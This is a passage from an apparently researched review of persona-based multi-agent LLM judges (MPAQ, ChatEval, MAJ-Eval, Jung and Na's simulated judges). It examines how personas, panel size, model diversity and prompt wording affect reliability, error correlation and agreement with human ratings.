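The personas never see one another's output. For the argument that outlawing marijuana violates a person's right to choose what to put in their body, the model produced this panel:

| Persona | What it examines | Whole number | Decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal scholar | Constitutional rights, personal autonomy | 8 | 0.8043 |
| Public health expert | Health effects, benefits and risks | 7 | 0.7529 |
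| Sociologist | Social attitudes, effects on communities | 8 | 0.7817 |
| Economist | Taxation, market effects | 7 | 0.7119 |

The average is 0.7627, close to the human score of 0.7554. The explanations are less convincing. The economist lists higher tax revenue as a strength, and the public health expert lists reduced stigma, but the argument mentions neither. Both assess legalization instead of the argument for it.

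MPAQ is meant to simulate each persona's reasoning, but the model writes each score before its explanation, so the explanations also can't affect the scores. When Jin and colleagues reversed the order, the correlation with human scores fell slightly.

### How much the tailoring adds

The larger dataset, IBM-Rank-30k, has 6,315 test arguments on 15 topics that do not appear in the training data. The smaller one, IBM-ArgQ-5.3kArgs, has four test topics. All the methods in the table run on Llama 3.1 8B, and the figures are Spearman correlations with the human scores.

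| Method | IBM-Rank-30k | IBM-ArgQ-5.3kArgs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned single judge | 0.572 | 0.480 |
| CompAQA, which compares arguments in pairs | 0.579 | 0.506 |
| MPAQ without personas | 0.578 | 0.497 |
| Four sampled runs without personas, averaged | 0.583 | not reported |
| MPAQ with fixed personas | 0.591 | 0.521 |
| MPAQ | 0.600 | 0.521 |

Personas help here, and the test set is far larger than ChatEval's 80 questions. Averaging four runs without personas produces only about a fifth of the gain on the larger dataset, so most of the gain does not come from averaging repeated runs.

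Tailoring the personas to the argument mattered much less. Fixed personas provided 0.013 of the 0.022 gain on the larger dataset and almost all of the gain on the smaller one. Tailored personas reduced the average error in the scores from 0.156 to 0.146 on the smaller dataset and from 0.125 to 0.120 on the larger. Fine-tuning had a much bigger effect than either kind of persona. The best model without fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.437 on the larger dataset, well below the fine-tuned 8B single judge.

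The effect is small partly because the generated personas are not very varied. The model used about 20 personas per topic, most often sociologists, economists, ethicists and legal scholars. Each topic had about 421 test arguments with four personas each, so the average persona appeared about 85 times, and most panels were new combinations of the same few personas.

The personas also seldom disagree by much. The datasets don't record who the annotators were, so during training every persona had to predict the same overall human score. To test how far apart the scores could get, Jin and colleagues had two personas look only for strengths and two only for weaknesses. The gap between the highest score from the first pair and the lowest from the second averaged just 0.049. Without annotator profiles, no one can check whether the economist persona grades arguments as economists do.

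### Thirty-two judges with personality profiles

In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (2026) test chatbots with a fixed pool of 32 judges. Each judge has an occupation, an age, a region, a level of expertise and a value between 0 and 1 for each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Eight judges are experts, 17 are intermediate and seven are novices. One expert is a 46-year-old chief technology officer from the United States, with high conscientiousness (0.72) and low agreeableness (0.38).

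A coordinator agent ranks the judges for each task by expertise and personality, for instance favoring conscientious judges for complex tasks. Panels consist of the top four or top eight judges in this ranking.

Each judge holds its own conversation with the chatbot, and the judges do not talk to each other or grade a shared text. After every reply, the judge records a score and any problems or strengths in a private diary. The program also tracks the judge's trust, frustration, engagement, patience and fatigue. In an example about an access error, the CTO scores a generic reply 0.4 because it ignores the error code he supplied, while a novice student scores the same reply 0.8 for its clear instructions.

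The experiment had 15 tasks in five areas, including software support, education and healthcare. All 32 judges did every task with two pairs of models, for a total of 960 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged GPT-5.4, and GLM-5 judged DeepSeek V3.2.

For comparison, 43 people held 86 conversations with GPT-5.4. On the same task, a person's score differed from a simulated judge's by 0.188 on average, and from another person's by 0.201. Jung and Na conclude that the judges' scores are indistinguishable from human ones. But similar gaps don't show that people and judges agree on which tasks the chatbot handled well. Across the 15 tasks, the two groups' published average scores have a correlation of only about 0.22. That estimate is rough, since each task had three to ten human raters, but it is weak support for replacing people with simulated judges.

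### Reliable scores and new problems

Jung and Na measured how increasing a panel's size changes the reliability of its average score and the number of distinct problems it finds.

Reliability here is the share of the variation in panel scores that comes from real differences between tasks, not from chance differences between judges and conversations. If a single judge has reliability r, the average of N judges has reliability

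R = N × r / [1 + (N − 1) × r].

With r = 0.29, this gives reliabilities of 0.62 for four judges, 0.77 for eight and 0.93 for 32, matching the values Jung and Na report for the Sonnet judges. The growth is the ordinary effect of averaging out noise, and it levels off because reliability can't exceed 1, though Jung and Na describe it as logarithmic.

The number of distinct problems grows differently. After merging findings with similar wording, Jung and Na fitted the curve

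D = 7.8 × N^0.69,

so doubling the panel yields about 61% more findings. Eight judges reach 82% of the 32-judge panel's reliability but find only 42% as many problems. The exponent depends on how similar two findings must be to count as one, and ranged from 0.47 to 0.90.

Adding judges to a panel keeps revealing new problems because some problems are rare. If each judge has a 50% chance of finding a problem, at least one of eight judges will almost certainly find it. If the chance is 2%, a panel of eight finds it 15% of the time and a panel of 32 finds it 48% of the time.

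These goals require opposite treatment of an unusual observation. When only one of eight judges notices a failure, averaging dilutes its low score and makes the panel's result more stable. But for a developer looking for faults, that observation may be the panel's most useful output. Invented complaints also raise a count of findings, however, and Jung and Na do not report checking the findings one by one.

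### Which goal the personas serve

Jung and Na first tested the personas on three tasks, with eight judges in each condition.

| Panel | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Findings per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Eight detailed personas | 0.087 | 13.2 |
| Eight simple personas | 0.160 | 9.0 |
| No personas | 0.164 | 8.6 |
| One detailed persona, repeated eight times | 0.151 | 12.8 |

Jung and Na first concluded that both growth curves required detailed personas. A later version of their paper adds a much larger control that contradicts this. Thirty-two identical agents without personas did all 15 tasks. The reliability of their average score was 0.931, compared with 0.929 for the persona panel, and the exponent for discoveries was 0.67, compared with 0.69. Jung and Na now accept that neither curve depends on diverse personas.

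Personas therefore don't visibly improve reliability, which comes from averaging. When all 32 judges repeated one task, the correlation between their first and second scores was 0.003, so judges that were harsh the first time were no more likely than others to be harsh again. Jung and Na attribute most of the variation in scores to judges probing the chatbot from different angles, but on this evidence chance is a simpler explanation.

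The case that personas help find problems is stronger. The detailed personas produced about 47% more findings per conversation than the simple ones. But one persona repeated eight times did nearly as well as eight different ones, which suggests detail in the prompt matters more than variety. These counts include duplicates across conversations, so a varied panel might still find more distinct problems.

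Expertise has a clearer effect. The eight experts found problems in 114 categories, and the seven novices found problems in 60. In a task about intermittent timeouts, an expert began by naming the services involved and describing when the failures clustered, which tested whether the chatbot could make a precise diagnosis. A novice's opening message gave no technical details, so it didn't test this. This advantage depends on the judges holding their own conversations. In MPAQ, every persona reads the same argument, so a persona can notice something new but can't produce new evidence.

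The contribution of the personality traits is harder to see. All the trait values lie between 0.32 and 0.75, so the pool has no extreme personalities. Jung and Na found that more neurotic judges became more frustrated, but the program is designed to raise their frustration, so this mainly confirms that the program works as written.

Some newer designs replace such profiles with evidence about users. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), which covers user interface evaluation, criticizes earlier work for treating a persona as an "ungrounded trait label" and bases each persona's ratings on documented evidence. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives a model a real evaluator's past judgments, reasons and interface activity, and has it predict that person's next judgment. A designer can then compare the prediction with the person's actual judgment, which isn't possible for an invented persona such as a CTO.

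### Hand-written jurors are still in use

*ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026), released in May 2026, uses three default jurors, called rigorous, lenient and contrarian, to evaluate AI agents for jobs such as customer support and medical triage. In the experiments, the program put each agent through 25 turns of attempted manipulation, and the jurors then read the whole transcript. Each juror scored five qualities, including safety and task success, from 0 to 10. When their scores for a quality differed too much, they debated and scored it again. The final score was the median.

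A single extreme juror usually shifts the median less than the average. For scores of 2, 7 and 8, the median is 7 and the average is 5.7. But because the contrarian juror looks for hidden failures, two of the three jurors lean toward harsh scores, and the median may often be one of theirs. Bousetouane reports no test without the personas, so the personas' effect is unknown.

A follow-up, *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026), deliberately uses hand-written jurors. Experts write the jurors and scoring rules once and reuse them for every test, which spreads the effort over many tests and allows comparisons between versions of an agent. One experiment compared agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7 with the same jurors and settings. The 4.8 agents scored a median of 1.03 points higher when Llama 3.1 8B ran the evaluation and 0.80 points higher with Qwen3 32B, but 0.60 points lower in the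 only pair tested with a 4B Gemma model. Keeping the jurors fixed is therefore not enough for a stable comparison if the model running the evaluation changes.

### A better fit or the same panel

Generating personas for each text makes comparisons between texts harder. Suppose a panel's score is the text's quality plus the average leniency of its members. If every text has the same panel, leniency adds the same amount to every score and does not affect the ranking. If each text has its own panel, leniency varies from one text to the next. When the leniency of possible personas has standard deviation s, and each text gets n of them at random, the difference between two panels' average leniency has standard deviation

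s × √(2/n).

With four personas, this is about 0.71s, even if both texts are equally good.

In MPAQ, the effect is probably small. Replacing the economist in the cannabis panel with a second persona as generous as the legal scholar would raise the average by (0.8043 − 0.7119) / 4 ≈ 0.023, while MPAQ's typical error is about 0.12. The ablation also tests this directly, because fixed personas should have produced the better ranking if the harm from inconsistent panels outweighed the benefit of a better fit. They were slightly worse on one dataset and equal on the other.

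This result may not extend to panels built only from prompts. MPAQ trained all its personas to predict the same human score, which kept their leniency similar. Without such training, personas can differ much more in leniency, as the strict and lenient judges in *Beyond Consensus* did. Personas that differ enough to add new opinions can also make two panels' scores incomparable, and this trade-off is hard to avoid.

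How much this matters depends on the comparison. To choose the better of two answers to one question, a designer can generate personas from the question and have the same panel judge both answers, so that the personas fit the question and neither answer gets a more lenient panel. MPAQ could do something similar by generating one panel per topic, since its personas already repeat so often. Comparing average scores across different topics, or this year's system with last year's on new questions, requires either a fixed panel or a set of human-scored texts to calibrate each new panel.

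Designers can also keep part of the evaluation constant. *Large Language Models are Diverse Role-Players for Summarization Evaluation* used three fixed roles whose scores could be compared across texts, although the other roles changed each time. *Open Rubric System* (2026) does the same with criteria instead of personas. Its general guidelines stay fixed, while the specific criteria and their weights change with each pair of answers. The model must state those criteria and weights before it scores, so a reader can see whether it judged two pairs by different standards.

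## Do different personas give different judgments?

Motger and colleagues note in their survey that debate systems rely mainly on personas for diverse perspectives. Whether personas provide them depends on what counts as diverse, because agents can differ in their wording, the criteria they mention, their scores or their mistakes.

### Four kinds of diversity

| What differs | Example | Effect on the average score |
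|---|---|---|
| Wording | One agent calls a summary "clear", another "easy to follow" | None |
| Criteria mentioned | One agent discusses grammar, another missing patient details, and both give a 4 | None |
| Scores | One agent gives every text a point less than the other | Changes the level but not the ranking |
| Errors | One agent overrates long texts, another underrates technical ones | The errors partly cancel |

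An agent's error is the difference between its score and the human reference score. Averaging the agents' scores doesn't remove any error they share, even if their explanations differ.

Different scores don't guarantee a better average either. For any one text, the squared error of the average equals the judges' average squared error minus the variance of their scores. Suppose people give a summary a 4, a neutral judge also gives it a 4, and a strict judge gives it a 3. The average squared error is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average score of 3.5 has a squared error of 0.25, while the neutral judge alone has none. Adding the strict judge raised the average squared error by 0.5, and the variance offset only half of that. MADISSE's agents also open with different verdicts, but only because the program assigns them.

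*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) distinguishes the spread of predictions from the independence of errors, and measures independence. The weights a program learned to give 15 models correlated at 0.48 with how independent each model's errors were, but at only −0.08 with the model's accuracy rank.

With s² for one judge's error variance and r for the correlation between two judges' errors, the variance formula for an average of n judges becomes

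s² × [r + (1 − r)/n].

For four judges,

- r = 0.2 gives 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.40 of one judge's variance
- r = 0.8 gives 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 0.85 of one judge's variance.

The typical error, the square root of the variance, falls by 37% in the first case and 8% in the second. The four judges are equivalent to 2.5 and 1.2 independent judges, respectively. A constant bias, such as the strict judge's missing point, does not appear in this formula because it neither varies between texts nor changes the correlation.

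### What agreement within a panel can show

ChatEval's two personas gave the same judgment in the mower example, but MAJ-Eval's personas, which have longer descriptions, disagreed with each other. Chen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement within each stakeholder group before and after the debate. The table shows their results averaged over the groups.

| Model and task | Groups | Alpha before debate | Alpha after debate |
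|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, storybook questions | 5 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Claude, medical summaries | 6 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, storybook questions | 5 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, medical summaries | 4 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Alpha rose in all 11 groups that ran on Claude, for instance from 0.61 to 0.86 among the medical researchers. On Qwen, it fell in eight of the nine groups, including the AI developers (0.46 to 0.25), and stayed at 0.54 in the other.

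With Claude, debate removed much of the difference between personas. After the discussion, a medical researcher's score predicted the rest of the group's scores well, so averaging the group added little. With Qwen, the differences seem to have remained, which is the purpose of MAJ-Eval's instruction not to mirror other agents.

But alpha can also fall because the scores bunched together. Suppose two agents give one text 2 and 3, and another text 5 and 4. Alpha, calculated with squared distances, is 0.70. If they move to 3 and 4 for the first text and 4 and 3 for the second, they are still one point apart on each, but alpha drops to −0.50 because the two texts now have the same average score. Chen and colleagues don't report how spread out the scores were.

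The disagreement before the debate may not come from the personas. Claude ran at a temperature of 1.0, so several copies of the same teacher would also have disagreed to some extent, and the study didn't include that comparison. Alpha measures agreement rather than accuracy, and judges can agree because they are all correct. After debate, the average correlation with human ratings rose for both models, although agreement rose for one and fell for the other.

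The same paper's Pearson correlations allow a rough estimate of how much the stakeholder groups differed from one another. If n groups have similarly spread scores and an average correlation of c with human ratings, their combined score has the correlation

c / √[r + (1 − r)/n],

where r is now the correlation between two groups' scores. Claude's five storybook groups averaged 0.49 and their combined score reached 0.53, which implies r ≈ 0.82. Simulated teachers, four-year-olds and AI developers evidently gave very similar ratings. For Claude's medical groups, r is about 0.80. Qwen's groups differed more, with about 0.56 on storybooks and 0.40 on medical summaries, but each was also less accurate. The average Qwen medical group correlated with people at 0.28, compared with 0.38 on Claude. Some of the extra variety was therefore probably noise, which averaging removes, and not a second expert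 opinion.

### How far a persona moves a rating

A cleaner test changes only the persona. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) had six models judge how relevant documents were to search queries. They used a standard prompt, then the same prompt with a line assigning one of five roles, such as a domain expert or an evidence checker. One role was deliberately mismatched to the query. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, the matching persona was a single parent campaigning for education reform, and the mismatched one was a nightclub interior designer.

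With personas, most of the larger models gave labels close to those from the standard prompt. Personas mainly made the judge stricter or more lenient, which changed the systems' scores but left their order largely intact. On the 54 queries of the older test set, Qwen2.5 72B's ranking of search systems had a Kendall correlation between 0.92 and 0.94 with the human-based ranking, whichever persona it had. The small Llama 3.1 8B was less stable, with a correlation of 0.90 with the standard prompt and between 0.63 and 0.85 with personas.

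The relevance of the persona made surprisingly little difference. Qwen2.5 72B did best with a mismatched persona, which agreed with human labels better than the standard prompt on 74% of those 54 queries. The domain expert from the same collection did so on 63%. Every persona lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people on both test sets. These results fit the doubt about ChatEval's personas, which also seemed to help on questions unrelated to their expertise. However, the judges read summaries of about 80 tokens instead of full documents, so an expert persona had little detail to examine.

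Personas have a much larger effect when a model describes itself than when it judges other texts. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters with different levels of ADHD symptoms and filled in questionnaires about themselves. The assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variation in their answers. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) cites earlier research in which personas strongly affected self-reports but had a limited effect on how models labeled outside texts. An agent that talks convincingly like a schoolteacher may therefore still grade as the model would without a persona.

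Concessions in a debate can mislead in the same way. In Qian's debates on survey questions, Qwen3.8-27B rated how far it agreed with its own earlier argument before and after an objection. Its most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, but the option it had chosen became no less probable. A reader would see real concessions in the transcript, but they would not change the result of a vote.

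### Whether personas reproduce real disagreement

Even when a persona changes a model's rating, the new rating may not resemble those of the people the persona represents. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this on 7,210 texts that 971 people had rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. The study gave 23 open models demographic profiles and compared the probabilities they assigned to the five possible ratings with the ratings the matching group had given.

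One text was a Reddit comment criticizing politicians who restrict what women can do with their bodies. Of four men, two chose the second-lowest offensiveness rating and two the middle one. Of four women, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle rating and one the highest. Both groups had the same average, but the women disagreed much more. With a male profile, Llama 70B's probabilities were close to the men's ratings. With a female profile, it put 84% on "not offensive at all" and almost nothing on the two highest ratings, so its probabilities did not reflect the women's disagreement.

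Four people per group are too few to establish a pattern, but the overall results show a similar weakness. The table shows how far a group's average rating differed from the overall average, and how far the group's profile shifted the ratings of instruction-tuned models, which people use as chatbots and judges. The scale runs from 0 to 1.

| Task and group | Real difference | Shift from the profile |
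|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, White annotators | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness, Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian annotators | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness, Black annotators | +0.028 | +0.003 |

The largest of these shifts was about a third of a point on the five-point scale. Some went in the right direction, but the profile for women produced a difference that hardly exists among people, and the profile for Asian annotators reversed a real one. Averaged over all groups, profiles barely changed how well these models matched people. The profiles improved the match for White annotators and men, and worsened it for Black and Asian annotators and women. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from the profiles.

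Occhipinti and colleagues attribute the shifts to stereotypes, and also find that profiles tend to push ratings in the same direction, largely regardless of the group. This matters for panels because averaging their ratings doesn't remove a shift that several personas share.

*The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (2025) found that giving models age and gender personas raised their agreement with some groups of people on whether texts were sexist and lowered it with others. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found little to gain from personas because models already agreed with different demographic groups about equally well. Disagreement among annotators was the best predictor of whether a model would disagree with an annotator.

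Demographic profiles could also reproduce only some of the disagreement among people. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hu and Collier in which persona variables usually explained less than 10% of the variation in human annotations. Most of the disagreement is between people with the same profile.

Even detailed profiles don't make a model reproduce the differences between individuals. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), GPT-4.1 received rich descriptions of real people and predicted their survey answers. Its average answer to each question tracked the human average, with a correlation of 0.77, but its predictions explained only 4.4% of the variation in how individuals departed from those averages. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports an extreme case from a questionnaire about attitudes to change. One model's average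 answer was 1.99, close to the human average of 2.07, but it answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts, even for a person who strongly disliked change and had answered 4.

These studies show that giving an agent a name, an age and a background is not a good reason to expect it to disagree the way a real person would. They don't refute MAJ-Eval, because its personas are mostly defined by an occupation and come with an explicit criterion.

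### Different models instead of different personas

An alternative to assigning personas is to give different models the same instructions. Verga and colleagues popularised this in 2024 with *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Their panel of smaller models from different families outperformed single large judges across six datasets, as Kohli recounts in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. In later measurements, different models still shared many errors.

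Kohli tested nine models from seven families on the logical relation between two sentences and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured errors in choosing between pairs of answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product information for online shops. All three studies convert the average error correlation r among n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / [1 + (n − 1)r], which is the variance formula rearranged.

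| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
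| *SynthAVE*: combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

*SynthAVE* offers the most direct comparison between changing the prompt and changing the model. Judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. By the variance formula, a panel of four judges from one family would have 65% of a single judge's error variance, and a panel of four from different families would have about 51%. The panel of 21 outperformed each of its members, but adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt.

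A low correlation between judges' errors is not always a good sign, however, because a judge that guesses at random also makes errors unrelated to anyone else's. The small open models in the study by Hossain and colleagues were right only 63% of the time on average, which partly explains their apparent independence. On the first dataset, the three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3% by majority vote despite sharing so many errors, while the mixed panel of 11 reached 91.5%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%.

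Using models from different companies does not guarantee different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models from the same provider tend to share more errors, but that accurate models also share more errors in general. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

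Some experiments even favor varying the prompt over varying the model. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that combining one model's verdicts across several phrasings of a prompt was more reliable than combining several models' verdicts on one phrasing. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) had one model answer several interpretations of a yes-or-no question, which often beat a vote among different models. In Hossain and colleagues' results, the two prompts on one model shared slightly fewer errors than different models did on one dataset, but clearly more on another.

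How much judgments differ may depend partly on what the prompt changes. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) used twelve prompts, each for checking a different aspect of a proof. Their combined verdict was more accurate than that of the best single prompt repeated twelve times, and their votes were less correlated. Putting all twelve instructions into one prompt did not work as well. By contrast, *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) changed only the character, asking models to answer reading questions as weaker or stronger students. The median overlap between the two personas' errors was 0.57, measured as the errors both made divided by the errors either made. If both made equally many, each shared about 73% of its errors with the other.

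The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that giving agents different things to check leads to different mistakes more reliably than giving them only different identities. ChatEval's Critic may be an example, since it has the separate job of questioning the other agents.

### Comments that the score leaves out

A persona can be useful without changing the score, because developers and writers also read the explanations. In the medical example from Chen and colleagues, ChatEval's two agents, General Public and Critic, both gave the summary of oxygen therapy a 4, so the average would have been the same without the Critic. General Public praised the summary's call for further research. Only the Critic added that it should have specified which types of studies were needed, which the writer could use to revise it.

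Lukas Wagner, one of MAJ-Eval's medical researcher personas, is a better example. He is concerned with AI systems that support clinical decisions, and he complained that the summary repeats phrases such as "small number". He was right, because one sentence attributes the review's limits to "the small number and small number available studies." The rest of the group missed this, and the panel's report describes the summary as fluent and grammatically sound. MAJ-Eval's aggregator still recorded his objection separately, which a system that reported only the group's average of 3 would not have done.

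People sometimes value such comments. Jung and Na showed participants the notes that simulated judges had made while testing the same chatbot. 41% of participants reported that the judges had found problems they had missed, and 19% reported the reverse. But these figures compare simulated judges with people, not judges with personas against judges without them. In the same study, the number of distinct problems grew almost as fast when identical agents did the testing.

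A persona can also raise a criterion that no reader needs, especially when its instructions require it to differ from the others. To show that personas improve feedback, researchers would have to compare them with a single judge that gets the same number of calls and is asked for further problems each time. The intended readers would then mark which comments from each method were correct and useful. Comparing average scores can't show whether the feedback improved, since the Critic's comment left the average at 4.

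## Why results with fixed roles are hard to reproduce and transfer

A panel with hand-written roles looks easy to reproduce, since anyone can copy its prompts. Chen and colleagues, who built MAJ-Eval, argue the opposite: other teams cannot reliably reproduce results from hand-written personas, and each new domain needs a new panel. Both views can be right, because they concern different demands:

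- *Repeatability:* the same prompts, run again on the same texts, give the same scores.
- *Reproducibility:* another team that designs its own panel for the same task reaches the same conclusions.
- *Transfer:* the panel keeps its human alignment on a new task, domain or underlying model.

### Running the same prompt again

Publishing a persona mainly helps with repeatability, and a fixed prompt can produce very consistent verdicts. In *CLEV* (2025), a GPT judge marked 100 answers true or false five times and gave the same verdicts every time, although its explanations varied. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, raising the temperature from close to 0 to 0.7 lowered agreement across five identical runs from a kappa of 0.89 to 0.39.

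However, a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical scores. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same prompts twice, and 24 of the judges ran at temperature 0. Between 63% and 100% of the verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model and the task.

A system's total score can also stay nearly the same across runs while many individual verdicts change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) studied Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a system's answers with a baseline's. Three runs with an unchanged GPT-4.1 judge gave the system 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 points out of 100. Between pairs of runs, the outcome changed on an average of 21.2% of the questions.

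Hand-written roles are easier to repeat exactly than generated ones, since MAJ-Eval might extract different personas on a second attempt, but this advantage disappears once someone saves the generated personas. Repeatability also doesn't settle whether a method is reproducible, because a published persona shows another team what the designers wrote but not how to arrive at it independently.

### What another team might write

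Chen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a "teacher" agent, which one study might tell to focus on grammar and another on student engagement. They do not compare two real panels that differ in this way.

Two studies might use different teacher roles to score the same two storybook questions: "what do you use to cut hay?", which lacks a capital letter, and another that is correctly written but dull. A model playing a teacher who cares about grammar might score them 2 and 5, while one playing a teacher who cares about engagement might score them 5 and 2. Even if each model gave the same scores on every run, the two studies would rank the questions in opposite orders. Publishing the prompts would explain the disagreement but wouldn't show which teacher is right.

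Dimensions cause a similar problem when a panel moves to a new task. "Clinical consistency" is useful for a medical summary but doesn't apply to a children's story, where a designer might ask about engagement. That mismatch is obvious, but it is easier to overlook a dimension that keeps its name and changes its meaning. In SummEval, a consistent summary contains only what the article supports, but in the storybook data, "contextual consistency" means that a question is grounded in the story and also introduces knowledge from outside it. An agent that penalizes any content that isn't in the source would judge summaries correctly but storybook questions wrongly, and its output would not reveal the mistake.

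### Rewording a judge's instructions

Two teams that agreed on everything else would still word their prompts differently. Studies have measured how rewording alone affects scores, but mostly with single judges that have no personas.

Bellibatlu and colleagues used 880 items from four tasks. Each judge evaluated each item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instruction. They subtracted the disagreement between repeated runs from the disagreement between wordings, so that ordinary noise would not count as sensitivity to wording. Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, by 5.7 points when they judged whether a statement was true, by 4.5 when they chose the better of two answers, and by 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Only the reductions for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded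 the 2 points that the researchers treated as practically important.

Some of the judges with the most repeatable scores were also among the most sensitive to wording. The table shows how often judges gave a summary exactly the same coherence score.

| Judge | Same prompt twice | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 66.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.8% | 79.2% |
| Mistral Medium | 97.8% | 89.2% |
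| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% |

Most of the scores that changed moved by a single point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five scores into "high" and "low", the average drop caused by rewording shrank from 18.1 points to 7.4. A panel that scores texts on a five-point scale is more sensitive to rewording than one that picks a winner.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found larger effects, using an original prompt and four paraphrases for each kind of judgment. Its text reports that kappa fell from 0.89 for identical prompts to 0.24 for reworded ones, although its main table gives an average of 0.40. In an earlier study that the paper cites, rewording the guidelines had a smaller effect on human annotators, lowering their agreement from 0.81 to 0.72.

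The same paper checked whether rewording changes which system comes out ahead by having a judge rank four models under each of the five wordings. The average Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.18 for factual questions, 0.64 for summaries and 1.00 for one set of conversations. Individual scores, however, were more stable for factual correctness (a kappa of 0.47) than for open-ended replies (0.28). This is probably because a ranking also depends on how far apart the systems are, so a small shift in scores can reverse two nearly equal systems, while a large shift may leave a clear winner in place.

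The effect of a prompt can depend on the models involved. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which concerns AI agents that call software tools, changing the prompt's format moved one judge's human alignment by more than 5 percentage points, while changing the temperature moved a judge's alignment by at most 0.6 points. With a different judge and a different system to evaluate, the format's effect differed in size, and on hard queries it could even reverse direction. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two prompts 20 times each on ten questions. Both prompts produced the same majority verdict on eight questions for one judge and seven for the other. However, one prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

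Other results are more reassuring. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) removed the list of valid scores from a prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 439 of 495 cases, the judge either matched the human score both with and without the list or missed it both times. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the best wording improved the correlation with human ratings by at most 0.02 over the original wording.

These findings are compatible with large disagreements between prompts. If two sets of scores each have a Pearson correlation of 0.5 with human ratings, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. They may be equally accurate overall but wrong about different texts, so two teams could report the same correlation with human ratings and still give the writer of a particular text opposite advice.

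If ChatEval's mismatched personas did help, averaging over different wordings may be part of the reason. When *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* averaged one model's scores over five wordings of the prompt, their correlation with human ratings rose from 0.47 to 0.55 on Topical-Chat, and from 0.42 to 0.54 and 0.49 to 0.54 on two other datasets. The experiment had no control that averaged five runs of one prompt, so repeated judging may explain part of the gain.

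### ChatEval on new tasks and models

The comparison in the MAJ-Eval paper also tests whether ChatEval transfers. Chen and colleagues kept ChatEval's General Public and Critic personas and ran them on two new tasks with three models. They also ran G-Eval, which uses a single judge, on the same tasks with the same models. The table shows overall Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Model | Storybooks, ChatEval | Storybooks, G-Eval | Medical, ChatEval | Medical, G-Eval |
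|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

The paper does not name the model behind ChatEval's 0.36 and 0.20 in the first row. It must be GPT-4, because the paper labels the rows for the other two models used for ChatEval.

GPT-4 was ChatEval's best model for storybook questions and its worst for medical summaries, where Qwen did best. A designer who chose GPT-4 because of the storybook results would have chosen badly for medicine. ChatEval's panel also didn't consistently beat G-Eval's single judge. It won with GPT-4 on storybooks and with Qwen on medical summaries, but lost the other four comparisons. A study that tested only one of these combinations could have reported that debate clearly succeeded or clearly failed, depending on the combination.

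Changing the model while keeping the same role descriptions also changed which qualities the panel's scores reflected. On storybook questions, ChatEval's correlation with human ratings of contextual consistency was 0.34 with GPT-4, but 0.08 with Claude and 0.04 with Qwen.

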